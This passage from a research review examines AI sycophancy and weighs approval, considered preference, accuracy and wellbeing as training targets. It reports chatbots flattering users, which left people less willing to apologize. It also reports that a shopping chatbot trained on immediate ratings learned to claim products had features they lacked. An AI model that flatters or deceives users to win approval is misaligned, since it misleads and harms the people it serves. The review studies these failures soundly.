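| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

"Repair" covered apologizing, trying to put things right and changing one's behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Neither the reply's tone nor labelling it as AI-written significantly changed these effects.

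People nonetheless rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and had more trust in the competence and integrity of their source. In the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use the supportive model again for similar questions. If developers trained models on these ratings, they would be rewarding the replies that made people less willing to apologize.

The main weakness is that the study compared against a critical model, with no neutral condition. According to the preprint, the researchers told the critical model in the live chat to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, or from people disliking a chatbot that condemns them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this omission and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

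In the live chat, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified and had little to apologize for. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, but participants were responding to situations that weren't their own. All three trials measured intentions straight after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether any relationship suffered. The sycophancy came from instructions or prepared text, so the trials provide evidence about whether sycophancy harms users, not about what causes it. Cheng and colleagues write that optimizing for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement, but none of their experiments tests this.

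### Three weeks of use

A longer trial included the neutral condition. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that uncritical support could do some harm. They made the neutral version by using a second AI pass to remove any validating language.

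After each session, users of the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful, reported a better mood and were more inclined to act on the advice than users of the neutral version. That advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people.

Over the three weeks, the sycophantic version was no better or worse for users' emotional wellbeing than the others. Its users reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family.

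So the trial detected no lasting gain in wellbeing from the extra approval, which may have slightly reduced social satisfaction. The evidence for that reduction is modest. Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice over human advice differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility, in how well people felt others understood them, or in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The evidence on this last point conflicts. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports three experiments in which sycophantic chatbots did raise people's opinion of themselves.

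In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic model blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral model did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The experiment did not measure willingness to apologize, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result from the *Science* trials. But it strengthens the suspicion that sycophancy's effects looked larger in those trials because the comparison model was disapproving rather than neutral.

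Another 500 participants had short conversations with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to cite useful advice, and those who picked the challenging version more often cited objectivity. A model trained on the majority's choice would also flatter people like the 45% who chose another version.

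Two other trials of sustained use of conversational AI, by Kirk and colleagues (2025) and Luettgau and colleagues (2025), found no discernible long-term benefits to wellbeing or psychosocial health, according to Sharma and colleagues. In surveys, people who often have personal conversations with AI report more anxiety and depression, but Ibrahim and colleagues caution that the direction of cause is unclear. People who are already distressed may be more likely to turn to chatbots.

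## What the evidence implies for wellbeing-based targets

People in the randomized trials gave higher ratings to a chatbot that left them less willing to apologize. Critics of approval training can build an argument for changing the target on results like this:

1. People sometimes approve of replies that leave them worse off.
2. Training on approval makes a model produce more of what people approve of.
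3. So it can make a model produce more replies that leave people worse off.
4. An assistant should do its users good.
5. So developers should train assistants on users' good instead of their approval.

The evidence supports the first three steps in some settings, especially personal advice. But step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. People want doctors to help their patients, yet medical schools grade students on whether they get the diagnosis right, because an examiner can check that. A defender of wellbeing-based targets has to show that wellbeing is a better training target than the other replacements for approval, such as considered preference or accuracy.

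### Interests instead of preferences

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six things that an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Revealed preferences are those that people show through their behaviour, and a thumbs-up is close to one. Gabriel finds three faults in them. People want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or discounting the future. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And people adapt to deprivation by wanting less, so their preferences understate what they deserve.

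Better information only partly solves the problem of people wanting things that are bad for them. Gabriel, following David Hume, notes that a person can be fully informed, reason well and still pursue such a goal. Targeting people's interests avoids this problem because interests don't depend on what a person wants. Gabriel's list of interests includes health, security, education, relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth, and people disagree about these much less than about which goals are rational.

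Gabriel nonetheless calls this target "incomplete". Stealing may be in someone's interest, and a list of interests doesn't settle what to do when people's interests conflict. Gabriel therefore treats harm to human interests as a rough limit on acceptable AI, and looks for a fair way to choose the principles that should guide it.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, goes further towards wellbeing. It argues that safety work mostly pushes models away from known failures one at a time, and that a model could avoid all of them and still do little for anyone's life. Training a model towards human flourishing might steer it away from forms of sycophancy that no one has catalogued yet. The paper supports this with an analogy to positive psychology, which studies what makes lives go well and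 has also turned out to reduce psychiatric symptoms. The analogy is a reason to test such training, but it is weak evidence about what the test would show.

Laukkonen and colleagues insist that flourishing be "user-authored". They want users to choose the long-term goals a system helps them pursue, which they call "consented guidance" as opposed to "technocratic imposition". Some users may prefer a system that just follows instructions.

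Requiring that users choose their own goals changes the wellbeing target, because a model that pursues a user's chosen long-term goals is largely serving that user's considered preferences. Those preferences conflict with wellbeing when someone's settled goals are bad for them. User authorship then favours the person's own goals, although Laukkonen and colleagues also reject satisfying preferences without regard to whether they are appropriate.

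### The standard of a good assistant

Rejecting preferences as the basic target of alignment does not require adopting wellbeing instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* but propose a target other than wellbeing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticize how developers infer what people value. The usual assumption, which is built into the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose well apart from random errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's errors are often systematic. If flattery consistently attracts votes, adding more raters averages out the random errors but not the bias toward flattery, and the reward model then scores flattery as if it were useful.

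"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. It concludes that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people affected. AI systems with other roles would have other standards.

On this view, an assistant asked to review a weak cover letter should say that it is weak, because a good reviewer would. Nobody has to work out whether the writer's life will go better as a result. A role can include caring for someone's wellbeing, as a nurse's does, without making wellbeing the quantity to maximize.

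### Asking for the rating later

The trials are evidence against training on immediate approval, but they barely test considered preference. A developer could still train on people's judgements, but collect them after people know how things turned out.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this. In its main task, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the specifications of the three products available. The shopper asks questions and then buys one product or none. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

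Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot using a language model that played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations. Depending on the training scheme, the language model judged them either on the conversation alone or after learning whether the product met the shopper's need. When the chatbot was trained on judgements of the conversation alone, satisfaction rose but the value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

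They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Nobody could have told from the immediate ratings alone which chatbot was giving bad advice. Liang and colleagues explain that such ratings mislead because someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and the chatbot's words shape that prediction. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by raising false hopes. Raising false hopes doesn't help if a simulator supplies the outcome without seeing what the chatbot said, even when the simulator is sometimes wrong.

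Shopping suits this method unusually well, because the shopper states a requirement and a specification sheet shows whether the product meets it. Nothing comparable shows that advice about a quarrel was bad. Asking users to rate the advice later would also fail to identify those who still believe what misled them, as many Claude users did. A simulator would have to predict from one person's account how a relationship will develop. Liang and colleagues expect that longer causal chains will need more elaborate simulation.

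A defender of wellbeing-based targets can also cite Gabriel's point that hindsight won't help someone who knows the consequences and still wants what harms them. That is true, but the evidence on sycophancy is mostly about people whom a chatbot misled or soothed, so we can infer little from it about how many users would knowingly choose harm.

### Rewarding accuracy

Much sycophancy is agreement with false claims, and correcting it requires no theory of the good life. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and auditing the preference data for agreement with invalid claims. Developers could then reweight the data so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated where users need correction. They could also give raters sources and more time. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived is another remedy of this kind. How well reweighting works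 is unknown, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced data.

Their grading scheme shows the limits of checking for accuracy. Besides valid, partly valid, invalid and unsupported claims, it has categories for contested claims, religious or value-based claims, and personal experiences that no outsider can verify. A user who writes that their husband doesn't respect them may be right, but a fact-checker can't confirm it. A reply can also flatter without saying anything false, by mentioning only the facts that favour the user.

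An accuracy reward could therefore do a great deal for medical, financial or mathematical questions. It has less to offer on personal conflicts.

### Kind values that reward agreement

A target that sounds like wellbeing can also bring flattery back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with AI judges. They started with 3,602 values drawn from real conversations with an AI and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They then asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each of the 20, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

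They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, against each rubric and against a paired rubric that favoured the opposite of the value. After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics and 37.89% for a neutral judge. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction. The average gap grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000, as would be expected if training amplified the difference.

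Emphasizing a value added only about 2 points compared with the neutral judge, and the researchers had chosen the values to produce the effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised the score and others lowered it. So a badly worded value can teach some flattery, at least to one small model, but kind values don't necessarily do so.

Ibrahim and colleagues found larger effects in their experiment on warmth, which they defined as how much a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. They trained models on replies rewritten to be warmer, which were meant to keep the original content. The warm models still made more mistakes than the originals, and the gap widened from about 7 percentage points to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Accuracy therefore fell most for people who may most need good advice. To check that fine-tuning itself wasn't to blame, the researchers trained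 three models on cold, direct rewrites of the same data. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 below.

These results count against warmth and supportiveness as targets, but neither is the same as wellbeing. A reply can come across as warm without improving how the reader's life goes, perhaps months later. A cold reply that sends someone to a doctor may do more for their wellbeing than a warm one.

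Training on wellbeing requires measuring it, and the easy measurements resemble approval. If a chatbot asks users at the end of a conversation whether they feel better instead of whether they approve, the same people are still judging the same replies at the same moment. In the three-week trial, a reward based on mood after each session would have favoured the sycophantic chatbot, which was no better than the others for emotional wellbeing.

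Wellbeing measurements taken later would be more trustworthy but much harder to use. Suppose one model raises life satisfaction by a hundredth of a standard deviation more than another. By a common rule of thumb (16 divided by the square of the effect), a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a trial before releasing a model, but not for every reply scored in training. Wellbeing may therefore be more practical as a test for finished models than as a training reward. Such a test could inform launch decisions like the one on GPT-4o.

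### Who decides what is good for a user

Approval at least comes from the user, whereas training on wellbeing requires somebody to decide what counts as a good life, and in practice that may be a company. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system built to encourage flourishing could carry hidden values, push people towards a narrow set of values and justify doing so as benevolence.

One reply is that any sensible list of what makes a life go well includes autonomy, as Gabriel's does. But a model that adds autonomy and other goods into a single total can sacrifice autonomy whenever the others gain enough. Rights offer firmer protection because they forbid some tradeoffs, though Gabriel cautions that they may be hard to guarantee in a system trained to maximize something. A fixed rule against manipulation would therefore protect users better than including autonomy in the reward.

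Disagreeing with a user is also not paternalistic, because a model that tells them they may be mistaken still leaves the decision with them. A model takes part of that decision away when it hides an option or exaggerates a risk to bring about a healthier choice.

People who want to defer to a chatbot are a harder case. Someone may ask it to decide whether they should leave their partner and promise to do whatever it says. Refusing overrides their wish, while complying may weaken their ability to run their own life. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users authorize the kind of guidance they want. But if users chose a setting after a short chat with each version, most would probably pick the sycophantic one, as in the experiment with unlabelled chatbots, and the choice would again reflect immediate approval. Consent would mean more if people knew what each version did and chose before they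 were in the middle of a quarrel.

### One quarrel, four targets

Suppose a woman's brother moved their mother's birthday dinner without asking her. She told him in front of the family that he had always been selfish, and they haven't spoken for two weeks. She asks a chatbot whether she was right.

Training on immediate approval would probably reward a model for telling a user that she was right to stand up for herself. Participants in the live-chat trial preferred replies of this kind.

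Training on considered preference would reward the reply she would choose after hearing her brother's side and seeing how the next month went. If he had moved the dinner because their mother was ill, she might well wish the chatbot had told her to ring him. But if she knew all this and still wanted him out of her life, training would reward replies that helped her cut him off.

A reward for accuracy would favour saying that she had a fair complaint, that one dinner is weak evidence for "always", and that her account alone can't settle who was right. It gives little guidance on whether she should ring.

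If a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her brother, the reply that best serves her wellbeing depends on her circumstances. If the two are usually close, the best reply helps them make up. If he has bullied her for years, the best reply may help her keep her distance. A target based only on her wellbeing could also reward the chatbot for exaggerating her fault, if guilt led her to call him sooner and that improved her wellbeing, because the target doesn't require honesty. It also wouldn't include her brother's wellbeing unless the developer added it.

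If a woman is in a dispute with her brother, training an AI for accuracy, considered preference or wellbeing would discourage it from simply taking her side. Evidence that approval training produces flattery is therefore a reason to stop relying on immediate approval, but it doesn't show which of the three should replace it. They differ on whether the AI should exaggerate when that would be useful, and on how it should respond if the woman has thought it through and still wants nothing to do with her brother. Experiments on sycophancy were not designed to settle either question.

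### What developers have written down

The leading developers' published rules combine several of these targets. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, describes the goal as models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the aim is to benefit users, not to raise revenue or keep people on the site when that does them no good.

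OpenAI's rules on wellbeing have become more specific. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI updated them in October 2025 to cover users who show signs of delusion or mania. Models should respond by "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". The update also added a section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI placed that section at the root level, the part of the document that no conversation can override, so users can't opt out of OpenAI's decision about this small part of their wellbeing. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is closer to a rule about accuracy.

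On autonomy, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorses intellectual freedom, meaning that AI should help people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to weigh users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, avoid sycophancy, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so users' considered preferences help determine what serves their wellbeing. Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, but its *Claude's new constitution* concedes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the constitution's ideals.

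A written rule against sycophancy did not stop OpenAI from releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the company's Model Spec prohibited sycophancy before that update.
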